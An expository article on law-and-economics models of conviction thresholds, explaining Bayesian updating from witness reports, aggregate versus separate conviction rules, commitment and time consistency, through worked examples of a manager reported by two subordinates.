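# Time-consistent conviction thresholds for evaluators who judge reported misconduct

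## Evaluators, reports and thresholds

A conviction threshold is the probability of guilt above which a court, company board or disciplinary panel penalises someone reported for misconduct. The body can announce its threshold in advance, but it applies the threshold only after the reports are in, when a different decision may look better. A threshold is time-consistent if the body would still choose it then. By the late 1960s, economists were studying plans that planners later want to abandon, and legal theorists were working out what probability of guilt should suffice for a verdict. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) combined the two subjects in a model of one potential offender and several potential accusers. The paper has several versions, which differ in their assumptions and results.

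### The parties and the order of moves

Suppose a manager has two subordinates, Ruth and Omar, and could threaten either of them in private to make them work unpaid hours. The manager is the actor, the person who may commit offences and whom others may report. Ruth and Omar are the witnesses, and each can see only the offence against themselves. The company's board is the evaluator, and it must decide whether to dismiss the manager. Dismissal here represents any conviction, meaning any adverse decision that severely harms the actor, such as a prison sentence or expulsion from a political party.

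The manager moves first and threatens nobody, Ruth, Omar or both. Each subordinate then learns whether he or she has been threatened and decides whether to report a threat, without knowing what the other will do. Finally, the board sees who has reported and convicts or acquits the manager. It never sees the threats, and it has no recording or document that settles whether they happened. A subordinate can keep silent about a real threat or report one that never happened.

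In the 2020 version, the manager gains 1 from each offence and loses an amount L on conviction. A manager who threatens both subordinates therefore ends up with 2 if the board acquits and 2 − L if it convicts. The witnesses want offenders punished, but reporting exposes them to a retaliation cost, the harm from revenge or stigma, which is higher if the board acquits. Each witness also has a private leaning for or against the manager, such as a friendship or a grudge, that is unrelated to the offence. Because of that leaning, a report is never proof. A subordinate with a strong enough grudge reports a threat that nobody made, and a loyal or frightened one says nothing about a real threat. An offence still makes a report more likely, since a witness who has seen one needs less of a grudge to come forward.

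Both silence and failed reports are common. Pei and Strulovici cite a 2016 survey by a US federal agency, the Merit Systems Protection Board, in which 21 per cent of women and 8.7 per cent of men had experienced at least one of twelve kinds of sexual harassment. Only a small fraction of these incidents led to charges. Of the harassment charges filed in 2017, 16 per cent had an outcome favourable to the complainant. These figures don't show how many of the remaining charges were true.

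Later versions change parts of this set-up. The revised *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021) lets the retaliation cost vary between witnesses, who still bear part of it after a conviction, whereas in the 2020 version all witnesses face the same cost and bear it only after an acquittal. The 2021 version also has exactly two witnesses and one kind of actor, while the 2020 version allows for any number of witnesses and for "virtuous" actors who gain nothing from an offence. The 2024 version has a new title, *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?* (Pei and Strulovici, 2024), but still compares the same two conviction rules. Pei (2026) lists it in a CV of early 2026 as a working paper at the revise-and-resubmit stage with the *RAND Journal of Economics*.

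### From a report to a probability of guilt

Before anyone comes forward, the board has some view of how likely it is that the manager threatened Ruth. Say that one manager in ten does such things. The odds are then 1 to 9: one chance that the offence happened for every nine that it did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

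odds after the report = odds before the report × informativeness ratio

The informativeness ratio is how many times more likely a report is if the offence happened than if it did not. If six in ten subordinates would report a real threat, and one in twenty would report a threat that never took place, the ratio is 0.60 / 0.05 = 12. Ruth's report moves the odds from 1 to 9 to 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 per cent. Counting managers gives the same answer. Among 1,000 managers with one such subordinate each, 100 commit the offence, and 60 of those face a report. Of the 900 who do not, 45 face a report. So 60 of the 105 managers who face a report are guilty.

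The starting odds matter as much as the witness's reliability. If only one manager in a hundred commits the offence, the same report from the same kind of witness raises the board's estimate of the probability of guilt to no more than 11 per cent. Silence is also evidence, though weaker: if one manager in ten offends and Ruth says nothing, the probability that the manager threatened her falls from 10 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

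In this numerical example, the starting odds and the ratio are assumed. In Pei and Strulovici, they depend on how often the actor chooses to offend and when the witnesses choose to report, and the actor and witnesses make these choices taking into account what the evaluator will do.

Omar's report concerns a different offence, since he knows only how the manager treated him. If he had watched the manager threaten Ruth, and his errors were unrelated to hers, his report would multiply the odds by 12 a second time and raise the probability that the manager threatened her to 94 per cent. As it is, if the manager's treatment of one subordinate has no bearing on the treatment of the other, Omar's report leaves that probability at 57 per cent. It does raise the probability that the manager threatened at least one of them. With both offences at 57 per cent, the chance that neither took place is about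 0.43 × 0.43, so the chance of at least one is about 82 per cent. The board needs to know whether to compare the 57 per cent or the 82 per cent with its threshold.

### The threshold as a balance of two errors

The usual way to set a threshold starts from the costs of getting the verdict wrong. Let p be the probability of guilt. Let C(wrongful conviction) be the cost of dismissing an innocent manager and C(wrongful acquittal) the cost of keeping a guilty one, each measured against the right verdict in the same case. Dismissal is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C(wrongful conviction). Acquittal is a mistake with probability p, and its expected cost is p × C(wrongful acquittal). The board does better to convict when

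p × C(wrongful acquittal) > (1 − p) × C(wrongful conviction)

Solving for p gives the conviction threshold, written π*:

π* = C(wrongful conviction) / [C(wrongful conviction) + C(wrongful acquittal)]

The board convicts when the odds of guilt exceed the ratio of the harm from a wrongful dismissal to the harm from a wrongful acquittal. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is a probability of one half, which corresponds to the "preponderance of evidence" standard. A board that regards a wrongful dismissal as nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 0.9. After Ruth's report, the probability is 57 per cent, well below that threshold. From starting odds of 1 to 9, a report would need an informativeness ratio above 81 to be enough. If six in ten victims report, that means fewer than one false report for every 135 subordinates whom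 the manager left alone.

Smith, in *Blame, Punishment and Intermediate Options*, traces this method to Kaplan (1968) and Cullison (1969) and works through an example from a criminal trial. He assigns a value of −100 to convicting an innocent person, 0 to acquitting one, 5 to convicting a guilty person and −5 to acquitting one. A wrongful conviction is therefore 100 worse than the right verdict and a wrongful acquittal is 10 worse, so the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. The threshold depends only on these differences, so adding the same amount to the values of both verdicts on an innocent person would not change it.

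Smith doubts that the method suits verdicts, because the calculation gives no reason to have only two. Suppose the court in his example could also impose a milder measure, worth −50 when it falls on an innocent person and 1 when it falls on a guilty one. Between probabilities of roughly 0.89 and 0.93, this measure would have a higher expected value than either conviction or acquittal. Yet people do not blame one another in proportion to the evidence. Smith imagines a school principal who suspects a pupil of defacing textbooks, hears of a possible alibi and cuts the detention from a week to two days. The natural reply is that a pupil who may not have done it should get no detention. Smith suspects that the expected-value argument is flawed, perhaps because the good of a right conviction and the harm of a wrong one do not belong on a single scale, but he does not settle on an explanation.

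A company board may have less difficulty than a criminal court, since it can move a manager to another team as a precaution without blaming anyone. Pei and Strulovici take no side in the dispute. They treat π* as given, note that one could derive it from the losses the two errors cause, and allow only conviction or acquittal in their basic model.

### Threshold, combination and penalty

A board can announce its conviction threshold, how it will combine several reports, and the penalty for a conviction. People often lump all three together as "strictness". The threshold sets how sure the board must be to convict, and the method of combining reports determines which claim it must be sure of. A heavier penalty changes neither, but it gives the manager more to lose.

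The penalty can still shift the threshold indirectly. If the board replaces dismissal with a fine, less is lost from a wrongful conviction but also from a wrongful acquittal, so π* changes only if the ratio of the two losses changes. Criminal courts often separate the decisions on guilt and punishment. As Smith notes, a jury may decide on guilt and the trial judge on the sentence. In *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici (2021) look for the reasons for this separation and also suggest that courts might vary the standard for conviction by crime. In their joint work, Pei and Strulovici mostly hold the penalty fixed at a level that is large compared with the gain from an offence, and ask how the evaluator should combine the reports.

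Most of the discussion concerns two conviction rules. Under the aggregate rule, the evaluator convicts when the probability that the actor committed at least one offence exceeds the threshold. Under the separate rule, the evaluator convicts when the probability of some specific offence exceeds it. Let θ₁ = 1 if the manager threatened Ruth and θ₂ = 1 if the manager threatened Omar, with each equal to 0 otherwise, and let **a** be the pattern of reports and silences that the board sees.

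- Aggregate rule: convict if Pr(θ₁ = 1 or θ₂ = 1 | **a**) > π*
- Separate rule: convict if Pr(θ₁ = 1 | **a**) > π* or Pr(θ₂ = 1 | **a**) > π*

Legal scholars call them the Aggregate Probabilities Principle (APP) and the Distinct Probabilities Principle (DPP). The two rules are the same when only one offence is possible. With two or more, the APP is easier to satisfy, because the probability of at least one offence is never lower than the probability of any particular one.

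Both the 2020 and the 2021 versions open with an example of how much the verdicts can differ. The threshold is 0.9. One actor faces two accusations, and the evaluator treats the offences as independent, each with a probability of 0.8. The probability that the actor committed neither is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the probability of at least one is 0.96. Another actor faces a single accusation and is guilty with probability 0.91.

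| | Most probable single offence | At least one offence | Separate rule | Aggregate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor accused twice | 0.80 | 0.96 | acquit | convict |
| Actor accused once | 0.91 | 0.91 | convict | convict |

An evaluator who follows the separate rule therefore acquits the first actor and convicts the second, who is less likely to have done anything wrong. Legal scholars have long argued over whether courts should add up charges to avoid such results.

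The figure of 0.96 depends on the two offences being independent. If the actor either commits both or commits neither, the probability of at least one offence is only 0.8, and the two rules agree on acquittal. If the actor never passes up both opportunities, that probability is 1. Pei and Strulovici also give a more extreme case, in which an actor has certainly committed exactly one of three equally likely offences. An evaluator using the aggregate rule convicts at any threshold, while one using the separate rule acquits even at a threshold of one half, because each offence has a probability of only one third.

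Criminal courts roughly follow the separate rule. Pei and Strulovici write in the 2021 version that firms routinely use the aggregate rule when they fire someone who faces several accusations.

Whichever rule the board adopts, its threshold also limits the wrongful conviction share, the fraction of convicted actors who committed no offence. If the board judges the probabilities correctly and never convicts below 0.9, at most one in ten of the managers it dismisses will be innocent. In the 2020 model, with the aggregate rule and a heavy penalty, the share is exactly 1 − π*, so at a threshold of 10 per cent, nine in ten of those convicted would be innocent.

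### Commitment and time consistency

Suppose the board has announced the separate rule with a threshold of 0.9, and the manager faces two accusations at 0.8 each. The board considers dismissing an innocent manager nine times as bad as keeping a guilty one. If a wrongful acquittal counts as a loss of 1, dismissal has an expected loss of 0.04 × 9 = 0.36, while acquittal has an expected loss of 0.96. On this case alone, the board would prefer to dismiss the manager, even though its announced rule requires acquittal.

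Commitment is the ability to fix a rule before the reports arrive and follow it afterwards, including in a case like this one. A time-consistent rule does not require commitment, because the evaluator would still choose it after seeing the reports. For this board, the aggregate rule at 0.9 is time-consistent because applying it only means repeating the cost calculation with the reports in hand. A threshold of 0.95 or 0.7 would require commitment, as does the separate rule wherever it leads to a different verdict.

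Which rule the board would choose after the fact depends on what it counts as an error. If it considers a dismissal wrongful unless it can point to a specific incident that happened, it may well choose the separate rule. Pei and Strulovici observe that either rule can be the evaluator's best choice under some preferences. They nevertheless hold that the separate rule takes commitment in practice, because once a case is before the evaluator, acquitting someone who is almost certainly guilty of something is hard to defend.

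Time consistency is best known from macroeconomics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called a policy consistent if in every period it is the best choice given what has already happened, and given that policymakers will choose later policies in the same way. The plan that is best at the outset often fails this test. A government that wants no houses on a flood plain should refuse to build dams there, but once the houses are built, it does better to protect them. People who foresee this build there anyway. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it does not require a greedy government or a conflict between groups.

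Managers and subordinates, like the house builders, act on what they expect the board to do later. For this reason, Pei and Strulovici analyse two kinds of evaluator in the 2021 version. One is a designer who commits to a probability of conviction for every possible pattern of reports. The other is a judge who first reads the reports, forms a belief about what the actor did, and convicts if that belief passes the threshold under the aggregate or the separate rule.

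## Why the threshold chosen after the reports differs from the one announced before

A board that has announced the separate rule may later want to dismiss a manager whom the rule protects. When only one offence is possible and only one person can report it, the two rules coincide, and the board instead wants to acquit a manager it promised to convict. The prospect of dismissal can affect whether the manager decides to threaten Ruth, but by the time she reports, the manager has either threatened her or not, and no verdict can change that. The board can then affect only whether this verdict is right, unless it is also considering its reputation with later managers.

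### One manager and one witness

A small example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The manager gains 1 from threatening Ruth and loses 10 if dismissed. Ruth reports with probability 0.6 after a threat and 0.1 without one, so the informativeness ratio is 6. The board's threshold is 0.9, and it never convicts without a report. Let x be the probability that the manager offends and q the probability that the board convicts after a report. The manager compares two expected payoffs:

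- offending: 1 − 10 × 0.6 × q = 1 − 6q
- abstaining: −10 × 0.1 × q = −q

A potential offender does better by offending if q is below 0.2 and by abstaining if it is above 0.2. The board computes the odds of guilt after a report as 6x/(1 − x). These odds exceed 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, only if x is above 0.6.

If the manager never offends, every report is false and the board acquits, so the manager may as well offend. If the manager always offends, the board convicts on every report, and the manager would do better to abstain. When each side anticipates the other, the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, has the manager offending with probability 0.6 and the board convicting after one report in five, which leaves both indifferent between their two choices.

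Among 1,000 such managers, 600 threaten their subordinate, and 360 of these are reported. Of the 400 who threaten nobody, 40 are also reported. The board dismisses 80 of the 400 reported managers, 72 of them guilty and 8 innocent, so 528 offenders keep their jobs. The offence rate does not depend on how much managers gain from an offence, because 60 per cent is the rate at which a report is just convincing enough for the board to act on it. If offences were any rarer, the board would stop convicting, and offences would become more common again.

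The ban on convicting without a report also rules out a second equilibrium, in which every manager offends and the board dismisses them all, whether or not anyone complains. A manager who expects dismissal in any case has no reason to refrain from offending. Pei and Strulovici exclude this outcome by assumption because it violates the presumption of innocence.

### Convicting only the innocent

If the board commits in advance to convict after a randomly chosen 21 per cent of reports, offending yields 1 − 1.26 = −0.26 and abstaining yields −0.21, so no manager offends. Ruth's counterparts still make 100 false reports per 1,000 managers, so the board dismisses 21 managers, about 2 per cent of the total. The board knows that all 21 are innocent and would acquit them if it could reconsider. Managers who foresaw this would start offending again, and the offence rate would return to 60 per cent.

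| Per 1,000 managers | Offenders | Guilty and convicted | Innocent and convicted | Guilty and acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.9, no commitment | 600 | 72 | 8 | 528 |
| Threshold 0.5, no commitment | 143 | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| Commitment to convict on 21% of reports | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

The promise is worth making even on the board's own scale, which counts a wrongful dismissal as 9 and a wrongful acquittal as 1. The weighted errors total 8 × 9 + 528 = 600 without commitment and 21 × 9 = 189 with it. These totals leave out the harm to the 600 people whom managers would otherwise have threatened. The board's values are the same at both dates, but the later calculation takes the manager's conduct as given. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to convict a person known to be innocent will not accept adding the errors up this way, and Smith's doubt that the two kinds of error belong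 on one scale applies fully here.

With a threshold of 0.5, a report only has to raise the odds of guilt to 1 to 1, so offending falls to one in seven, and half of those convicted are innocent. Weighted 9 to 1, the errors total 280, less than half the total at a threshold of 0.9. But a board that kept those weights would not apply the 0.5 threshold once it had received a report. To apply it, the board would have to bind itself in advance or hand the decision to someone who minds wrongful dismissals less.

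For a general informativeness ratio R, penalty L, and probabilities r₁ and r₀ of a report with and without an offence, the equilibrium is

x = π* / [π* + R(1 − π*)]  and  q = 1 / [L(r₁ − r₀)]

The penalty appears only in the second formula. If the manager loses 20 from dismissal instead of 10, the board convicts after one report in ten instead of one in five, and 60 per cent of managers still offend. If the loss is less than 2, managers gain by offending even when every report leads to dismissal. Better evidence does reduce offending. If false reports became half as common, the ratio would rise to 12 and the offence rate would fall to 43 per cent.

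### When the witness also reacts

The example fixes Ruth's behaviour, but in the 2020 version of Pei and Strulovici's model the witness chooses whether to report, and the penalty then matters a great deal. Her payoff is zero after a conviction. After an acquittal it is ω, minus b if the offence took place, and minus c if she reported. The term ω is her private leaning towards acquittal, drawn from a normal distribution, b is the strength of her wish to see an offender punished, and c is her loss from retaliation.

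If the manager has threatened Ruth, silence gives her ω − b and a report gives her (1 − q)(ω − b − c). She therefore reports when her leaning is at or below a cutoff:

ω* = b − c(1 − q)/q

If the manager has not threatened her, the term b drops out and the cutoff is

ω** = −c(1 − q)/q

The two cutoffs always differ by b. When the penalty rises, the board must convict less often to keep the manager indifferent. A report is then more likely to fail and expose Ruth to retaliation, so both cutoffs fall by the same amount. This moves them into the tail of the normal distribution, where a gap of b makes a large proportional difference to the probability of a report, so false reports decline proportionally faster than true ones. The table shows this for b = c = 1, a standard normal distribution and a threshold of 0.9, which are illustrative values and not from the paper.

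| Conviction after a report | Penalty required | Real offences reported | False reports | Informativeness ratio | Offence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 | 74% |
| 25% | 187 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 | 35% |
| 20% | 3,790 | 0.13% | 0.003% | 43 | 17% |

By Proposition 1 of the 2020 version, the informativeness ratio goes to infinity and the probability of an offence goes to zero as the penalty grows without bound. After a report, the probability of guilt stays at exactly π*, so the evaluator is always willing to convict and doesn't need to commit in advance.

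This result depends on the retaliation cost c being above zero. If c is zero, the cutoffs are b and 0 whatever the board does. With the values above, the ratio then stays at about 1.7 and the offence rate at 84 per cent, however heavy the penalty. The risk of retaliation makes every witness less willing to report, but it deters a larger proportion of those with nothing true to report. Pei and Strulovici show that even a small c is enough if the penalty is large.

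This is hard to read as good news for victims, since about one in 740 comes forward in the last row of the table, and reports are credible because they are so rare. The result is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. The ratio grows without limit only if strong grudges are as rare as they are under a normal distribution. If the tail fell off exponentially, the ratio would stay constant. Pei and Strulovici also allow for a few witnesses who accuse or stay silent regardless of what they saw, and they let this group's share go to zero before they raise the penalty. The order matters because if just one witness in 1,000 accused the manager no matter what, the ratio in the last row would drop from 43 to about 2.3. With two witnesses, the result still holds under the separate rule, but under the aggregate rule heavy penalties make reports less informative.

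### Trials of people known to be innocent

People known to be innocent are also convicted in a setting with no witnesses to persuade. Siegel and Strulovici consider a defendant who knows whether he is guilty and a court that can commit to any sentence for each combination of plea and evidence. In the best scheme, the court first offers the defendant a fixed or random sentence if he admits guilt. If he refuses, he goes to trial. He then receives the highest permitted sentence if the evidence is sufficiently more likely to have come from a guilty person than from an innocent one, and otherwise goes free. Siegel and Strulovici derive both the plea bargain and the all-or-nothing verdict from the court's aims rather than assuming them.

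Guilty defendants are more likely than innocent ones to face strong evidence at trial, so the court can set a plea sentence that the guilty are just willing to accept and the innocent turn down. As a result, everyone who goes to trial is innocent. The court must still convict those against whom the evidence happens to be strong, because if it acquitted everyone, no guilty defendant would accept the plea.

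The conflict arises even when a court does not aim to deter crime. Siegel and Strulovici study one court that cares only about punishing the right people after an arrest, and another that also cares how many crimes people commit. Both must convict innocent defendants. The first court uses the threat of conviction only to draw out confessions. The second may also want to reduce a plea sentence after the confession, because discouraging crime may require a harsher sentence than it would choose for a person it knows to be guilty.

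A small departure from the ideal scheme makes the convictions easier to defend. Guilty defendants are indifferent between plea and trial, so sending a few of them to trial does little harm to the scheme. Siegel and Strulovici suppose that 90 per cent of defendants are guilty, that one guilty defendant in ten refuses the plea, and that conviction requires evidence at least ten times as likely under guilt as under innocence. Of 1,000 defendants, 90 guilty and all 100 innocent ones then stand trial. Evidence that just meets the requirement raises the odds of guilt from 0.9 to 1 to 9 to 1, a probability of 90 per cent. A jury with a threshold of 0.9 would be willing to convict, even if it understood who tends to refuse a plea. But the court cannot order one guilty defendant in ten to refuse. That figure, like the 60 per cent of managers who offend, depends on the choices of people who are indifferent.

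Siegel and Strulovici also assume that the court can change its sentences without affecting the evidence, which they acknowledge is a demanding assumption. It would fail wherever the evidence consists of reports from people like Ruth, who consider what the evaluator will do before they speak.

### Heavier penalties and the standard of proof

A heavier penalty was useless in the first example, but Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that it can be counterproductive. In earlier models, the size of a fine and the chance of having to pay it were separate choices, and the best policy was often to check rarely and impose the largest possible fine. Andreoni shows that under a "reasonable doubt" test, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime, and he concludes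 that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

One way a heavier penalty can increase offences is by changing the ratio of the two losses, which raises the threshold. If the board in the example responded to a heavier penalty by moving its threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, the offence rate would rise from 60 to 76 per cent.

At the end of a trial, courts commonly ask how likely guilt is, given the evidence. Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar and economist at Harvard, questions whether this probability is the right quantity to test. Kaplow (2024) contrasts it with the likelihood ratio, the usual name for the informativeness ratio. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow explains that if deterrence is the only aim, the best standard of proof maximises the difference between the chances of a correct and an incorrect sanction. In the example, dismissal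 after every report gives a difference of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, while dismissing everyone or nobody gives a difference of zero.

This calculation does not depend on how common offences are, but the probability of guilt does, so the two approaches give different thresholds. A standard that deters well makes offences rare, and the rarer they are, the less likely it is that the next person reported is guilty. A board that decides by the probability of guilt will therefore abandon an effective standard because it has made offences rare.

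Kaplow (2011) weighs deterrence against the "chilling" of desirable behaviour, meaning that people give up useful activities that might expose them to a mistaken sanction. Under the board's commitment to convict on 21 per cent of reports, an innocent manager faces an expected loss of 0.21. If giving honest but unwelcome appraisals is what exposes managers to false reports, those who value that part of the job at less than 0.21 will stop doing it. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Kaplow finds that the factors that determine the best standard are almost entirely different from those behind the preponderance rule. He is writing about courts but also about private decisions such as firing an employee. In either setting, an evaluator would need commitment to apply such a standard, because the standard would sometimes require a conviction when the probability of guilt is low.

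Tax audits have the same structure, except that the evaluator cares about money rather than guilt. Imagine a taxpayer who owes 10 but can file a false return and pay nothing. An audit costs the tax agency 4 and, if the return is false, brings in the 10 owed plus a fine of 10. If the agency could commit to auditing slightly more than half of the returns that claim no tax is due, nobody would cheat, so every audit would lose 4. But once the returns are in, the agency would rather save the 4. Without commitment, it audits only if at least one in five of these returns is false, so in equilibrium one in five of them is false.

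Here a larger fine does reduce cheating. If the fine were 30, an audit of a false return would bring in 40, and audits would be worthwhile for the agency even if only one return in ten were false. The board gains nothing comparable from a harsher dismissal. An honest taxpayer also suffers much less from an audit than an innocent manager does from losing a job, which makes the committed policy easier to defend. Kaplow, in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, likewise treats audits of randomly selected acts separately from investigations that begin with a particular harmful act, and finds important differences between them.

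### How people respond to mistaken verdicts

All these arguments assume that potential offenders respond to the difference between what happens to the guilty and to the innocent. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, tested this with 192 students in Milan. Each student decided whether to take €10 from another participant. A thief kept the money but paid a €10 fine if convicted. The experimenters set the chances that a thief would escape the fine and that an honest participant would have to pay it.

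In theory, a person who cares only about the average amount of money should treat the two errors alike. Theft fails to pay if

fine × (1 − chance of wrongful conviction − chance of wrongful acquittal) > gain

Rizzolli and Stanca trace this result to Png (1986). The expression in brackets is the same difference between correct and incorrect sanctions that Kaplow would maximise. But for someone who dislikes risk, wrongful convictions should weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. An innocent person who pays the fine has no stolen €10 to offset the loss, so the same fine hurts them more than it hurts a thief.

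In the first study, 48 students made decisions under every combination of errors, starting with €10 of their own.

| Wrongful acquittal | Wrongful conviction | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 0% | 81.3% |
| 0% | 50% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |

Both errors increased theft sharply. Wrongful convictions had a slightly stronger effect, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the second study, 144 students each made one decision under one set of conditions. The share who stole was 75.0 per cent with a 50 per cent chance of wrongful acquittal and 91.7 per cent with the same chance of wrongful conviction, a statistically significant difference.

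Rizzolli and Stanca then changed the starting sums so that the sums at risk under one error matched those originally at risk under the other. The pattern reversed, with 94.4 per cent stealing when faced with wrongful acquittals and 77.8 per cent when faced with wrongful convictions. The students responded to how much well-being they stood to gain or lose, and showed no special aversion to wrongful convictions as such.

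The experiment supports the first half of the commitment argument, that the prospect of errors changes behaviour beforehand. It cannot test the second half, because no participant plays an evaluator who might go back on an announced rule. It also gives a reason to distrust the exact figure of 21 per cent in the example, because 29.2 per cent of the students stole even when verdicts were always correct and stealing therefore brought no financial gain. Real managers would also differ from one another, so a board that made offending only just unprofitable would not stop all of them.

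Nurhan and Short (2025), in *Modeling Crime Response to Deterrence*, build such differences into their model. People gain different amounts from crime, the police investigate some of them, and each investigation produces evidence of varying strength. A judge convicts when the probability of guilt exceeds a threshold. Crime can never fall to zero, for the same reason as with the board: if nobody offended, the judge would convict nobody, and people with something to gain would start offending. But a heavier penalty does reduce crime in this model, unlike in the example with Ruth. Her report can multiply the odds by at most 6, whereas the model's evidence has no maximum strength, so some cases pass the threshold even when crime is rare.

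If the evidence separates the guilty from the innocent well enough, crime is lowest when the threshold equals the crime rate. The judge then convicts whenever the investigation and its evidence together make guilt more likely than it was at the start. This maximizes the difference between a guilty person's chance of conviction and an innocent person's, so it meets Kaplow's criterion for pure deterrence. It also means the threshold must be very low where crime is rare.

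Nurhan and Short call theirs a toy model and do not base its parameters on data, but their numerical example gives an idea of the harm from lowering the threshold. With the penalty held fixed, a threshold of 0.56 leads to a crime rate of 20 per cent, and the judge convicts 2 per cent of innocent people. Lowering the threshold to 0.19 reduces the crime rate by only one percentage point, to 19 per cent, and raises the wrongful conviction rate to 18 per cent. (The formula in the paper gives closer to 15 per cent.) By the same formulas, the share of convicted people who are innocent rises from about one in seven to nearly half.

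## How the two rules change what offenders and witnesses do

When Ruth is the only witness, a heavy penalty makes both offences and reports rare, and the reports are credible. If the manager can also threaten Omar, the outcome depends on how the board combines the two reports. Pei and Strulovici prove in the 2020 version that the one-witness result also holds under the separate rule. Under the aggregate rule, reports carry almost no information when the penalty is heavy, and the probability of an offence approaches the conviction threshold.

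The payoffs are the same as in the one-witness model, where L is the manager's loss on conviction, b is the strength of a witness's wish to see an offender punished, and c is a witness's loss from retaliation after an acquittal. Ruth's and Omar's leanings are independent, and in the basic model neither cares what the manager did to the other.

The board convicts with probability q(1,1) after two reports, q(1,0) after a report from Ruth alone, q(0,1) after a report from Omar alone, and q(0,0) after no report. Pei and Strulovici set q(0,0) to zero and assume that an extra report never makes conviction less likely. Otherwise a manager might welcome some reports and would have no reason to retaliate for them.

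### How one offence changes the cost of another

A threat to Ruth makes her more likely to report, but the harm her report does to the manager depends on Omar. If Omar is silent, her report raises the probability of conviction by q(1,0) − q(0,0). If he reports too, it raises it by q(1,1) − q(0,1). A manager who has also threatened Omar is more likely to face a report from him, so what matters is which of these two increases is larger. The second offence adds more to the risk of conviction than the first when

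q(1,1) + q(0,0) − q(1,0) − q(0,1) > 0

If the expression is positive, the offences are substitutes, so a manager who has committed one has less reason to commit the other. If it is negative, they are complements, and a manager who commits one will want to commit both. If it is zero, committing one offence doesn't change the risk added by the other. When Ruth and Omar behave alike, the risk added by the second offence minus the risk added by the first equals the expression multiplied by (r₁ − r₀)², where r₁ and r₀ are the probabilities of a report with and without an offence.

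A board that convicts after 20 per cent of double reports and never after a single report has a value of 0.2, so offences are substitutes. If it also convicts after 10 per cent of single reports, the value is zero. If it convicts after every double report and after 70 per cent of single reports, the value is −0.4, and offences are complements.

### The aggregate rule

When L is large, a board that uses the aggregate rule with a threshold of 0.9 never dismisses a manager on one report, and after two reports it does so with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. If the board sometimes dismissed a manager on one report, the probability of at least one offence would have to be 0.9 or more after that report. A second report always raises this probability, so the board would certainly dismiss the manager after two. Each offence would then add so much to the risk of dismissal that, with a large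 enough L, no manager would offend. But offences cannot disappear altogether, because the board would then stop dismissing managers, just as it would with one witness.

Of the four probabilities, only q(1,1) is now positive, so offences are substitutes. In equilibrium, the manager is indifferent between committing no offence and committing one, and would do worse by committing two. Some managers threaten nobody, some threaten only Ruth and some threaten only Omar.

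Because of this restraint, if the manager has threatened Ruth, she can infer that Omar is safe and will report only if he has a strong grudge. If the manager has left her alone, Omar may well be the victim and is more likely to report. His likelihood of reporting matters to Ruth because her report can lead to a conviction only if he reports as well.

Let Q₁ be the probability that Omar reports when the manager has threatened Ruth, and Q₀ the probability that he reports when the manager has not. If Ruth reports, the board convicts with probability q(1,1)Q₁ in the first case and q(1,1)Q₀ in the second. These products take the place of q in the one-witness formulas, so Ruth reports a real threat when her leaning towards acquittal is at or below

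ω* = b + c − c / [q(1,1)Q₁]

and an imaginary one when it is at or below

ω** = c − c / [q(1,1)Q₀]

With one witness, the two cutoffs always differed by b. Here the gap is narrower because Q₁ is smaller than Q₀. A real victim hesitates because they expect to be the only one to report, while a person with only a grudge can hope that someone else will report too.

As L grows, the gap shrinks to zero, and people report at almost the same rate whether or not the manager has threatened them. By Theorem 1 of the 2020 version, the informativeness ratio of the two reports together tends to 1, and the probability of an offence tends to π*. As with one witness, the probability of guilt must equal the threshold after the reports that sometimes lead to conviction. Because those reports barely change the odds when L is large, the probability of guilt must have been close to the threshold before anyone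 reported.

Some illustrative values, which are not from the paper, show the size of the effect. Let b be 1, c 0.01 and the threshold 0.9, with leanings drawn from a standard normal distribution. At a penalty of about 23,000, there is an equilibrium in which the manager threatens one of the two subordinates with 85 per cent probability. Ruth puts the probability that Omar will report at 2.3 per cent if the manager has threatened her and 3.2 per cent if not. She reports a threat 3.5 per cent of the time when the manager has threatened her and 2.3 per cent of the time when he has not, a ratio of about 1.5. Two reports therefore raise the odds of guilt from 5.8:1 to only 9:1. Of a million such managers, about 854,000 threaten someone, and the board dismisses 118.

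### The separate rule

Under the separate rule, Omar's report affects the case about Ruth only if the two offences are correlated. Pei and Strulovici show that the offences cannot be correlated when L is large.

If the offences were negatively correlated, Omar's report would make a threat to him more probable and a threat to Ruth less probable, and Ruth's report would do the reverse. The most probable single offence would then be less probable after two reports than after one, so the board would be at least as willing to convict on one report as on two. But an extra report is not allowed to reduce the chance of conviction. Both conditions can hold only if the board always convicts, whether it receives one report or two. With a heavy penalty, this would stop all offences, which is again impossible in equilibrium.

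If a manager's offences were positively correlated, each report would support the other, and the board would be most confident after two. It could not convict every time it received two reports, because that too would stop all offences. The probability of the most likely offence would therefore have to equal the threshold after two reports and be below it after one, so the board would convict only on two reports. But this would make the offences substitutes, and a manager who sees them as substitutes does not tend to commit them together.

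Only independence is left, and it requires the substitutes test to give exactly zero. With q(0,0) = 0, this means

q(1,1) = q(1,0) + q(0,1)

The two terms on the right must also be equal, because otherwise the manager would threaten only the subordinate whose report carried less weight. A second report therefore doubles the probability of conviction, which is why Pei and Strulovici call that probability linear in the number of reports.

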